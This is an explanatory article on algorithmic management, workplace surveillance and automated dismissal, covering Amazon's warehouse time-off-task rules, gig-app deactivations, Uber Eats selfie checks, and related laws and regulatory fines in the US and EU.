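# Algorithmic Workplace Surveillance and Automated Dismissal as a Red Line for AI

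## What are algorithmic management and automated dismissal?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do, wholly or partly, what managers do: assign, monitor, evaluate, reward and discipline work. Examples include programs that draw up next week's shifts or rank sales staff on a shared screen. Ride-hailing and delivery apps built their businesses on it, and warehouses, call centres, hotels and offices now use it too. The software does not have to use artificial intelligence. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses a definition broad enough to cover any computer-programmed procedure that coordinates labour, which could include a spreadsheet formula.

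Workplace surveillance is the collection of data about people at work. The Joint Research Centre classifies digital surveillance by what the employer tracks. Physical monitoring tracks where workers are, using cameras, sensors and GPS in vehicles. Activity monitoring records what they do on a computer or phone, including keystrokes, screens, calls, emails and websites. Software that does this on work devices is often called bossware. Time monitoring records working hours, for 37% of EU workers, and entry and exit, for 36%. Algorithmic management relies on data from surveillance, but many employers collect the data and still have people do the managing.

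Automated dismissal occurs when software decides to end someone's job or access to work, without any person exercising real judgment. Work apps use the term "deactivation" for suspending or closing a worker's account, which ends that worker's access to paid work on the app. A deactivation may be automated or ordered by a person.

California lawmakers use a wider term, automated decision system (ADS), for software whose score, ranking or recommendation makes a decision about a person or helps someone make it. *SB 7* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on such systems that the governor later vetoed, describes products that rank workers, predict their behaviour or direct their tasks. WorkTime scores office staff for productivity and distraction from their computer activity. Trackforce sends security guards on patrols and alerts a supervisor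 when one falls behind. Another product uses staff surveys and personnel data to produce a "Union Vulnerability Index" of groups or sites that might organise.

Most of these products do one job each, but an LLM agent can do many. It is a large language model, the sort of program behind ChatGPT, connected to tools such as email, cameras and schedules so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. An employer could in principle give such an agent instructions in ordinary English to do all the monitoring, evaluating and dismissing of staff.

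### From a record to a dismissal

In an automated dismissal, software records a worker's activity, turns the record into a score, compares the score with a rule, recommends an action and carries it out. For example, an invented worker named Dana answers the phone for an insurance company.

1. The phone system records the length of each call, the gaps between calls, the tone of the conversation and the rating that the customer leaves afterwards.
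2. Software turns this into a weekly score out of 100. Half of the score is speed, as a percentage of a target of 12 calls an hour; tone makes up 30% and customer ratings 20%. Dana took 9 calls an hour, or 75% of the target. With 80 for tone and 60 for ratings, her score is 0.5 × 75 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 73.5.
3. The software compares the score with a rule: three weeks in a row below 75 triggers action. This is Dana's third.
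4. The software recommends dismissal and drafts the letter.
5. The software sends the letter, blocks Dana's login and closes her payroll record.

Dana was slow because a storm had flooded part of the county and her callers had long, complicated claims. None of the five stages accounted for this. The outcome also depended on the target of 12 calls an hour, which someone at the company had picked months earlier. If the target had been 11, her speed would have counted as 82, her score would have been about 77, and nothing would have happened.

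Errors occur in the first two stages. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to score safe driving. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, so they lost a bonus. They could have lost their jobs if the company had dismissed drivers for low scores.

### Where the person stands

A person can step in at any of these stages or at none. That gives several degrees of automation:

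| Degree | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Stage 1 | Judges the work and decides |
| Decision support | Stages 1 to 4 | Looks into the case and may reach a different result |
| Nominal approval | Stages 1 to 4 | Signs off the recommendation without real scrutiny |
| Automation with appeal | All five stages | Looks at the case only if the worker complains |
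| Full automation | All five stages | Nothing, once the rule is in place |

The last three rows describe automated dismissal. In the fourth row, a person may eventually put things right, but Dana has no wages while she waits.

Decision support is hard to tell from nominal approval because in both cases a manager's name is on the letter. The difference is meaningful human review, which means review by a person who has the authority, information and time to reach a different result from the software. If Dana's supervisor can listen to the calls, knows about the flood and is free to withdraw the letter, the supervisor makes the decision. But if the supervisor has forty such letters to clear before lunch and sees only the figure of 73.5, the software has made it. Much of the argument over Amazon's warehouse system is about whether it is decision support or nominal approval.

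### At will, for cause, or neither

What Dana can do about the letter depends on where she works. In most of the United States, employment is at will, which means either the employer or the worker may end it at any time, for any reason or none. But an employer may not dismiss people for their race, sex or religion, or to punish them for using certain legal rights. Many union contracts require a good reason for dismissal, as does Montana law once a worker has finished probation. Outside these exceptions, an employer may dismiss a worker over a score of 73.5.

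Any American law against automated dismissal is odd in one respect, since it forbids an employer to do by software what at-will employment lets a supervisor do on a whim. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce raised a similar objection to SB 7, arguing that its right of appeal would undermine at-will employment, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill's sponsors replied that an automated decision system allows "swift decisions at a massive scale", which no supervisor can match, and that workers need a safeguard against its abuse.

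Most European countries allow dismissal only for cause, meaning a valid reason, usually the worker's conduct or ability or the needs of the business. The worker can make the employer defend that reason before a court or tribunal. German law requires a dismissal to be "socially justified" once an employee has served six months in a workplace of more than ten people. French law requires a "real and serious" cause and a meeting with the employee beforehand, so in France the insurance company would have to meet with Dana before stage five, and the flood would presumably come up. For-cause rules do not in themselves stop a company from letting software choose whom to dismiss, but the company must have a reason it can defend, and relying on a score alone in court would be risky.

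These protections apply to employees. An independent contractor is, at least on paper, a separate business selling a service, so when an app closes a contractor's account, the app's terms of service generally apply instead of dismissal law. Many ride-hailing and delivery apps have classed their workers as contractors, which can leave a courier with less protection than a cook employed by a restaurant.

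One remedy is to change the worker's status. According to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*, the EU's Platform Work Directive establishes a rebuttable presumption of employment, under which a worker counts as an employee, where the presumption applies, unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). SB 7 instead made status irrelevant by counting both employees and independent contractors as "workers".

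### How common the tools are

The best international figures come from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Between June and August 2024, the polling company Ipsos surveyed mid-level managers at 6,047 firms in six countries, in workplaces of 20 or more people. The survey covered 15 uses of software, from allocating schedules to detecting fatigue. The table draws on a later OECD summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, and on two accounts of the full results. These are Stan's *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (2026) and *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD.

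| Share of firms with software to... | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| do any of the 15 tasks | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| monitor conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% | 8% |
| sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

People quote the top row, but it is the least useful because it counts a firm as an adopter even if it only logs working hours by computer. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, object that such a broad definition groups these firms with others that combine intrusive surveillance with automated direction and scoring. The OECD itself attributes the high overall rates to the broad definition.

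The bottom row, which is more relevant here, shows that two-thirds of American firms use software to punish poor work and almost no European or Japanese firms do. The punishment may be a warning or a lost bonus, so the figure does not show how many firms let software dismiss anyone. The OECD summary lists regulation as one of several possible reasons for the gap, along with the attitudes of firms and workers and the state of dialogue between them, although Stan reports that the OECD attributes the gap to regulation. The American figures are also oddly similar across types of tool, at around 90% for each, and very few managers reported fewer than eight of the 15 uses, so some may have answered yes too readily.

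Nearly two-thirds of managers whose firms use algorithmic management tools reported at least one problem with them, according to the OECD. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, reported by 28%. The 27% who said they could not follow the software's logic are a concern for human review, since managers like these would be the reviewers. The same share saw inadequate protection of workers' health. Yet 60% thought the tools had improved their own decisions. American managers commonly believed the software reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

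Nearly 90% of managers said their firms had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. About 63% of firms claimed to consult workers, though TUAC points out that these consultations mostly involved managers.

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues surveyed 70,316 workers by telephone across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They asked whether "automatic" systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did work typically done by managers. Of the workers, 24% reported that software set their shifts, 21% that it set their tasks, and 12% that it ranked them against their colleagues. The closest these surveys come to measuring automated dismissal is the 7% who said their shifts could be automatically cancelled or suspended if their rating or score fell below a minimum. That share ranged from 1% in Finland to 16% in Spain.

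That 7% seems high next to the 4% of European firms whose managers reported software that sanctions poor work, especially as the figure for France, one of the four countries in the OECD's European sample, is 11%. But one survey counts workers and the other counts firms, and big firms have more workers and more software. Some workers may also be guessing how the system works, or managers may not consider a cancelled shift a sanction.

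More recent numbers suggest that algorithmic management is now common. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an EU poll from October 2026 in which 42% of small and medium-sized firms said they used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% listed performance monitoring among their current uses. Monitoring is heaviest in online platform work, which people do remotely through a website or app. In a survey for *Algorithmic control*, a report by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, three-quarters of the workers who responded reported constant time tracking, and half reported screen surveillance. None of these surveys counted dismissals by software, and there seems to be no reliable count for any country.

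### Where a red line could run

A red line marks a use of AI that a law or policy forbids whatever its benefits. Most rules on risky software instead allow a use under conditions such as notice, testing or a right of appeal. Advocates of a red line for automated dismissal have to choose whether it should limit what developers may build, what employers may deploy, or which decisions software may make.

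A red line on building AI systems would apply to developers, and might forbid anyone to create an LLM agent for the purpose of dismissing staff. This would prevent the harm before any employer could be tempted to use such an agent. However, an agent needs little more than access to email and a personnel system to fire people, and developers give agents that sort of access for many harmless purposes.

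A red line at deployment bars employers from using a tool but still lets vendors make it. SB 7 contained several lines of this sort, including a ban on systems that predict or infer a worker's behaviour, beliefs, intentions, personality or emotional state. That ban would have covered the union index. How much such bans cover depends on their definitions. As the OECD notes, rules written for AI, such as the EU's AI Act, apply to only some algorithmic management tools. They might not apply to Dana's score, which is a weighted average that a pocket calculator could produce.

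The remaining option is to keep the tool but bar it from making certain decisions. Under SB 7, an employer could not have relied primarily on an ADS to discipline, terminate or deactivate a worker. A human reviewer would have had to investigate and gather supporting evidence, though the employer could still have used the same software to set schedules. At Dana's company, this rule would let the software keep recording and scoring, but a person would have to review its recommendation before a dismissal letter went out. Dana's job would then depend on whether that person investigated the recommendation or simply approved it.

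## How do warehouse productivity systems lead to dismissals?

Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented case, partly because the company had to explain its system to labour officials when workers filed complaints. Staff use a handheld scanner to scan each item as they shelve, pick or pack it. Software logs the time of every scan and calculates two figures. The rate is the number of items a worker handles per hour, so a picker who scans 900 items in nine hours has a rate of 100. Time off task is the number of minutes in which the scanner records no activity. A fast picker who scans nothing for 40 minutes can face discipline for time off task despite having a good rate.

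Amazon's program in Canada, ADAPT, "automatically" identifies workers for termination, according to leaked internal pages described in PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan*. One worker there said the monitoring begins with the first scan of the day, the "fast start".

The software compares a worker's rate with a target. Amazon says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, adjusted for the season, and asks only for what the vast majority already manage. But if the whole team speeds up, the target rises too, and the slowest few can still miss it.

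Workers who fall short get warnings, and repeated warnings can lead to dismissal. Reuters found that Amazon issued more than 13,000 disciplinary notices in the year to April 2020 at its Staten Island warehouse in New York, which had about 5,300 employees. That is roughly two and a half notices per employee. Amazon warned one worker that it would fire him for six errors like his within a year.

### The Baltimore letter

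On 4 September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears complaints of unfair labour practices, in response to a worker's complaint about his dismissal. The lawyer wrote that the company's system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over quality or productivity, "without input from supervisors". Lecher (2019) made the letter public in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate*. Between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency, about a tenth of the workforce, according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*.

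The letter also described the role of managers, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. Managers went round each day to ask workers about their absences, and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. But after several warnings, the system fired the worker automatically. The lawyer added that Amazon used the same monitoring at all its North American fulfilment centres.

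Amazon said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed anyone, and told CBS News that managers could intervene. According to KUOW, Amazon said that its outside lawyer had made a mistake and that the company was trying to correct the record with the labour board.

Both accounts serve the company's interests. A lawyer defending a dismissal wants it to look like the routine result of a uniform rule, because a supervisor who had no part in it can hardly have acted out of spite. A press office responding to headlines about robots firing people wants to emphasize the supervisor's role. Managers' power to intervene matters only if they use it, and neither CBS News nor KUOW reports how often they did.

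### One shift in Staten Island

A second filing gives much more detail about the managers' role. Amazon's lawyers sent it to the labour board in February 2020 to rebut a charge that the company had retaliated against a worker for collecting petition signatures. Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon's Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022) describes the Staten Island warehouse guidelines included in the filing.

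On every shift, each manager used the software to find the "top offender", the worker with the most time off task. The manager then went through each gap with that worker and subtracted any time lost to a "true barrier", such as a broken machine. Paid breaks and team meetings also came off the total. If the top offender had good reasons for the time, the manager moved on to the worker with the next highest total. What remained after the subtractions determined the penalty:

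| Time off task that counts in one shift | No warning in the past 12 months | First written warning in the past 12 months | Final written warning in the past 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | No written warning | No written warning | No written warning |
| 30 to 59 minutes | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 60 to 119 minutes | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
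| 120 minutes or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

A worker could lose their job because of two hours in one day, or half an hour on each of three days in a year.

Amazon's template for managers included a sample shift from 17 March 2019 with five gaps:

| Gap | Minutes | Worker's explanation | Minutes that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:22 to 18:37 | 15 | Went to the wrong floor | 15 |
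| 20:00 to 20:05 | 5 | Equipment fault, which an assistant confirmed | 0 |
| 20:30 to 20:40 | 10 | Toilet | 0 |
| 21:13 to 21:23 | 10 | Talking to a colleague | 10 |
| 23:04 to 23:15 | 11 | Does not remember | 11 |
| Total | 51 | | 36 |

Thirty-six minutes is over the limit of 30, so a worker with a clean record would get a first written warning. (Amazon's template puts the total at 47 minutes, although the gaps add up to 51. Starting from 47 would leave 32, which is also over the limit.) A jammed conveyor would presumably count as zero, like the equipment fault, if the manager accepted the explanation. The toilet break also ends up counting as zero, but its ten minutes are still included in the total that the software uses to pick the top offender. Workers told Vice that they skipped water and toilet breaks for fear of discipline.

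If the manager had judged the wrong floor to be an honest mistake, only 21 minutes would have counted and there would have been no warning. But the scanner's record counts against the worker by default, and the worker has to remember, hours later, what happened at 23:04.

In another case from 2019, the scanner recorded 3 hours and 57 minutes of inactivity for one worker, who could justify only 1 hour and 12 minutes. The remaining 2 hours and 45 minutes exceeded the two-hour threshold, and Amazon dismissed the worker.

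On paper, time off task at Staten Island was closer to decision support than to full automation, because a manager spoke to the worker and could change the result. But managers had far more discretion over how many minutes to count than over the penalty, and the guidelines required them to find someone to question on every shift, even if nothing had gone wrong.

Vice also obtained a list of 18 workers whom Amazon dismissed at this warehouse between 1 January and 25 February 2020 for more than two hours off task in a day. The company had earlier said that time off task and missed rates together accounted for less than 1% of its terminations in 2019. That figure is hard to reconcile with the dismissals in Baltimore, where the site had about 3,000 workers. Its 300 dismissals would be under 1% of terminations only if more than 30,000 people had left in about a year. Baltimore may have been unusual,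 or Amazon may have enforced its rules less strictly by 2019.

### What Amazon changed

In June 2021 Dave Clark, then head of Amazon's consumer business, told US staff that the company would average time off task over a longer period. He said the metric was mainly for finding faulty tools and processes, and only secondarily for identifying weak performers.

Averaging helps a worker who has one bad day. Suppose the worker in the sample shift has 36 minutes that count on Monday and 4 on each of the next four days. The average is (36 + 16) / 5 = 10.4 minutes, well below 30. A worker with 32 minutes every day still averages 32 and gains nothing. How much the change helped depends on the length of the averaging period, and Business Insider noted that Clark did not give it. Amazon did not answer when Vice asked in 2022 whether the Staten Island rules still applied.

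*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee (HELP) under its chairman, Bernie Sanders, lists three requirements that Amazon still imposes on warehouse workers. Workers must complete a set number of tasks per hour, finish each task within a time limit ("takt time"), and keep "unknown idle time", or time off task, below a limit. The committee also found that Amazon continued to discipline workers for being slow.

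### The French fine

In France the dispute was about the monitoring itself. On 27 December 2023 the data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the group's large French warehouses, €32 million. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), three of the company's indicators broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law:

- "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
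- "Idle time" flagged a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL accepted that Amazon had good reason to use scanners, but objected that workers might have to justify every pause even though the company already had plenty of live data to run its warehouses. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* puts the number of quality indicators at 43. Amazon told the regulator that idle time is usually caused by a technical problem, a worker needing help, or an unauthorised break. Only the last is the worker's fault, but the scanner cannot distinguish between the three causes.

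The regulator also objected to Amazon keeping the full data on every worker for 31 days. It thought weekly totals would be enough to assess and train people.

Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and won on the indicators. On 23 December 2025 the court ruled that they went no further than the company's legitimate interests required and did not excessively harm workers' privacy, health or safety, according to *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest from ACA-Europe, an association of administrative courts. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the court saw Stow Machine Gun as a way to catch errors that did not force anyone to work at a given speed. The court also found that idle time recorded only pauses of more than ten minutes, and that latency covered only the moments around scheduled breaks, a narrower reading than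 the CNIL's.

The court agreed with the CNIL that Amazon could not justify keeping all the details for 31 days, but it cut the fine to €15 million. Amazon had not contested some smaller breaches, such as failing to inform temporary workers properly. Under the ruling, French data protection law lets the company time a worker's pauses, as long as it does not keep all the details for a month without good reason. Neither the CNIL nor the court addressed whether Amazon may dismiss someone over those pauses.

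### Injuries

Critics also say that workers hurt themselves trying to keep up with these systems. The Senate HELP Committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also found that in each of the past seven years Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses. The first gap is smaller because the industry average includes Amazon, which is large enough for its injuries to raise it.

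Amazon objects to the comparison. It measures itself against warehouse employers with more than 1,000 employees, since its own buildings in that category average 1,400. This is fair on size, but few other companies run warehouses that big, so the comparison group may consist largely of Amazon's own warehouses. Amazon also says that between 2019 and 2023 it cut its rate of recordable injuries (those needing more than first aid) by 28%, and its rate of injuries that made a worker miss at least a day by 75%. These are substantial improvements if the figures are right, but they look larger because they are measured from a bad year. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024) reports that injuries had surged in 2019.

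Amazon's main argument is that speed cannot be causing injuries, because injuries fell while deliveries got faster. But delivery speed is different from the speed at which people pick and pack. Amazon attributes its faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers and cutting out steps rather than to "pushing people harder". If so, the trend cannot show whether pushing people harder injures them.

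Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study that began in 2020, looked at two policies the company had adopted temporarily during the pandemic: more time off, and a pause in discipline for workers who missed speed requirements. Both lowered the risk of injury, and the team asked to make them permanent, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Company leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity, then told the team to change the focus of its work.

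This is the most relevant evidence for automated dismissal because it concerns the threat of discipline as well as the pace of work. It is not conclusive. Much else changed in warehouses during the pandemic, so the effect of any one policy is hard to isolate. Amazon says that its economists reviewed the study and found it flawed, and that the company never used the study.

The other study, Project Elderwand, found in 2021 that workers who pick items off shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or about one every 18.5 seconds, before their risk of lower-back injury rose, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. Workers told the committee that they regularly exceeded this limit. Amazon never enforced it, and the committee cites documents that give the possible effect on "customer experience" as the reason.

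Amazon says Elderwand was a pilot to test whether forced breaks would slow the work and reduce muscle and joint injuries, and that the breaks did not work. The committee agrees that short breaks had no effect, but criticizes Amazon for continuing to use them instead of capping the number of movements. The failure of the breaks is not a reason to reject a cap.

Amazon has a stronger reply in a case from Washington state, where safety inspectors had cited it for exposing workers to ergonomic hazards. After six weeks of testimony, which included criticism of Soteria, a judge threw out the citations and ruled that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal. Such a ruling is weaker than a finding that the work is safe, but the judge heard sworn testimony from both sides, whereas the committee relied heavily on workers' accounts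 and on documents they supplied. It did so partly because Amazon gave it only 285 documents in 18 months, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff.

Amazon's warehouses therefore probably injure more people than other companies' do, and the pressure to work fast is plausibly one reason. It is unclear how much of the harm comes from the software's warnings rather than from heavy, repetitive work in general.

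### Quota laws

Five US states have passed laws on warehouse quotas. California passed the first, AB 701, in 2021, followed by New York in 2022, Minnesota and Washington in 2023, and Oregon in 2024. The laws apply to large employers. California's covers those with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, while Minnesota's threshold for a single warehouse is 250.

Under AB 701, an employer must give each worker a written description of all their quotas and what may happen if they miss one. A worker who suspects a quota is unlawful can ask for their own speed data for the last 90 days. If the employer punishes the worker within 90 days of the request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

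A quota is unlawful in California if it prevents workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following health and safety law. Employers may not discipline workers for missing such a quota, or one the employer never disclosed. The other four states have similar rules, with some additions. Washington's definition of a quota expressly includes standards that divide a worker's day into time on and off task. In Minnesota, an injury rate at least 30% above the industry average triggers a state investigation.

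The best-known penalty came in June 2024, when California's Labor Commissioner announced fines of $5.9 million against Amazon for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands. Amazon had not given workers written notice of their quotas. It appealed, arguing that it did not need to give notice because it has no fixed quotas and judges workers against their peers. If that argument succeeded, employers could avoid the law by using targets that depend on coworkers' future performance, since they can't write those down in advance. The commissioner considered this exactly the sort of system AB 701 exists to prevent.

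The fines were $100 per violation and totaled about an hour and a half of Amazon's 2023 profit, which was $36.9 billion for the year. They were for missing paperwork, so Amazon could comply fully without reducing the pace of work. Almost three years after AB 701 took effect, the Senate HELP Committee found that Amazon was still imposing speed requirements while publicly denying it, though the findings were national and not specific to California. Federal safety penalties are small too. The maximum is just over $16,000 per serious violation, and the proposed penalties for more than 50 violations by Amazon over two years totaled less than $300,000.

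A federal bill, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, would go further by banning dangerous quotas nationwide as well as requiring disclosure, according to Senator Edward Markey's office (2024). Markey and three other Democrats introduced it in May 2024, and a bipartisan version followed that September.

The state quota laws regulate quotas but not dismissals. An employer that properly discloses a lawful quota may still let software dismiss workers for missing it. Bills on automated decisions, such as California's SB 947, are meant to address this gap. The quota laws also protect only warehouse employees, so they don't cover Amazon Flex drivers, who deliver the company's parcels as independent contractors.

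## How do delivery and ride-hailing apps cut workers off?

Flex drivers work without a supervisor, as do most couriers and ride-hailing drivers. The app offers them jobs, tracks their work and can lock them out. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), the deactivation policies of Uber, Lyft, Shipt, Instacart, DoorDash and Amazon Flex cover theft, harassment and violence, but also late deliveries, low ratings and poor vehicle maintenance. Most disputes involve five triggers, and a worker who has done nothing wrong can set off any of them:

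| Trigger | What the app registers | How an honest worker can set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Low ratings | An average below the app's minimum | A customer is annoyed that the shop ran out of something |
| Lateness and cancellations | Missed delivery windows, dropped jobs | The warehouse hands over the parcels an hour late |
| Suspected fraud | A detour, or a trip accepted but not completed | A road is closed, or the passenger never turns up |
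| Failed identity selfie | A photo that does not match the one on file | The software fails to recognise the worker's face |
| Customer complaint | An accusation, such as drunk driving | The passenger lies after an argument |

Minimum ratings are stricter than they look. *Fired by An App* (2023), a report by the drivers' association Rideshare Drivers United, says that a score of 4.6 out of 5 typically puts an Uber or Lyft driver at risk of being cut off. A driver averages 4.6 if 60 of every 100 passengers give five stars and the other 40 give four.

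Workers often learn they have been cut off when they try to log in. They can appeal through the app or by email, usually to call-centre staff who have little authority to overturn the decision, according to Human Rights Watch. They earn nothing from the app while they wait. When the delivery app Favor accused one Texas worker of failing to complete a delivery, she sent photos and location data to show that she had. Favor reinstated her a week later, but by then she was behind on her rent.

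Shipt, a grocery app, told another worker that more than 10% of her deliveries were late. Her screenshots showed that only one of more than 60 was late. She took the required online course anyway, because it seemed easier than appealing, and Shipt then deactivated her account for not taking it. She had to repeat the course twice to get her account back.

An app can also cut off someone's work while leaving their account open. After a one-star rating, another Shipt worker got only two or three orders in a four-hour shift. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) points out that a worker in this position can't tell whether the app has lowered their ranking or demand has fallen. The worker may also have no single decision to appeal.

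### Amazon Flex

Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021) draws on interviews with former managers and 15 Flex drivers, four of whom said Amazon had wrongly dismissed them. Flex software checks whether drivers reach the delivery station on time, finish their route within a set time and follow customers' instructions. It rates each driver Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk. About 95% of parcels arrive on time and without problems, and the software looks for patterns in the other 5%.

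Stephen Normandin had delivered parcels in Phoenix for almost four years when, in August 2020, Amazon began sending him to apartment complexes before dawn, while the gates were still locked. The app's instructions were to leave the parcels at the office, which was also closed. He also had to return some parcels because a locker would not open, and his rating took six weeks to recover. On 2 October, Amazon emailed him that his standing had "dropped below an acceptable level" and that it was ending his contract.

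Neddra Lira, a school-bus driver in Texas, received an email on 1 October calling her one of Amazon's "best delivery partners". The next day, another email said she had violated the terms of service but did not explain how.

Amazon gives drivers ten days to appeal, and Normandin and Lira both did. Over the next four weeks they received replies signed with different names, and Normandin got the same text from two different people. On 28 October each got a final refusal signed "SYAM". Lira stopped paying her mortgage, and her car was repossessed two days after Christmas. She paid $2,800 to get it back. Drivers can also pay $200 to take a dispute to arbitration, a private alternative to court, but few do.

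Amazon called the drivers' complaints anecdotal and said it investigates every appeal. It also told The Batch (*When Algorithms Manage Humans*) that managers review drivers whom the software flags for poor performance, and that an algorithm does not make the final decision. But people who had worked on Flex told Bloomberg that managers reviewed cases hastily, if at all, because they had their own targets to meet. One former employee said dozens of part-time seasonal workers with little training handled problems for millions of drivers. By these accounts, Flex was closer to nominal approval, or to automation with appeal, than to decision support.

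Fifteen drivers are too few to show how often Amazon dismisses Flex drivers by mistake. The former managers' evidence is more telling because it explains why Amazon might tolerate the mistakes. They said the company expected errors but thought trusting the software was cheaper than paying people to investigate, as long as drivers were easy to replace.

### The selfie check

Apps ask workers for selfies partly to stop people who have passed the background checks from lending or renting their accounts to people who have not. Software compares the selfie with a photo on file.

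Pa Edrissa Manjang, who had delivered for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire since November 2019, repeatedly had trouble with these checks, according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. In 2021 the company removed him from the app because of "continued mismatches" in his photos, according to his lawyers, Bates Wells. His union and the commission, which is Britain's equality regulator, funded his case.

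Manjang's claim, filed in October 2021, was for harassment, victimisation and indirect race discrimination. Indirect race discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one racial group at a disadvantage. Uber Eats asked the tribunal to strike out the claim, but the judge refused. The two sides settled for an undisclosed sum while the case was still at a preliminary stage (Moss, 2024, *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim*). Manjang got his account back and continued to work for Uber Eats, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

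Because the case was settled, no tribunal ruled on whether the software made more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others, or on whether anyone had looked at Manjang's photos. Uber Eats said that people took part in its checks, but Manjang claimed that none took part in his, according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles drivers biometric ID verification discrimination case*.

The union also complained about the number of selfies the app demanded. When checks are frequent, a small difference in error rates can lead to a large difference in outcomes. Suppose the software wrongly rejects one group of couriers once in 250 selfies and another once in 50. With one selfie a day for 250 working days a year, an honest courier in the first group can expect one false mismatch a year, while one in the second can expect five, which looks much more like account sharing.

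### Fines in Italy and the Netherlands

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo. The first decision, in 2021, concerned about 19,000 riders. Foodinho gave each rider an "excellence score", based partly on feedback from customers and restaurants, and riders with higher scores could book shifts first. The Garante found that the company had not properly explained the system, did too little to ensure that the scores were accurate and fair, and gave riders no proper way to contest a decision or have a person review it. It fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to correct these failings.

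The next case began after a rider died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. Glovo's system then sent him a message that it had deactivated his account for breaking the terms and conditions. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully handling the data of more than 35,000 riders. The company had sent the same standard message for blocked and deactivated accounts, and had shared riders' locations with other companies without their knowledge. The Garante ordered it to rewrite the messages and banned it from using facial recognition to identify riders. The earlier €2.6 million fine does not seem to have achieved much, since riders still lacked a clear way to challenge a deactivation three years after the first order.

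In 2026 a Milan court put Foodinho and Deliveroo's Italian business under judicial supervision because of labour exploitation, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber just under €825 million. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The fine was based partly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which was also at issue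 in earlier Amsterdam judgments on Uber and its rival Ola.

Uber has stopped the practices but is appealing. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, by Sterling, reports Uber's claims that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes the fraud suspensions. It also weakens any argument that Uber needed to automate these decisions, since a single employee could have reviewed 126 cases in a year, or about one every three days.

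### What surveys of drivers show

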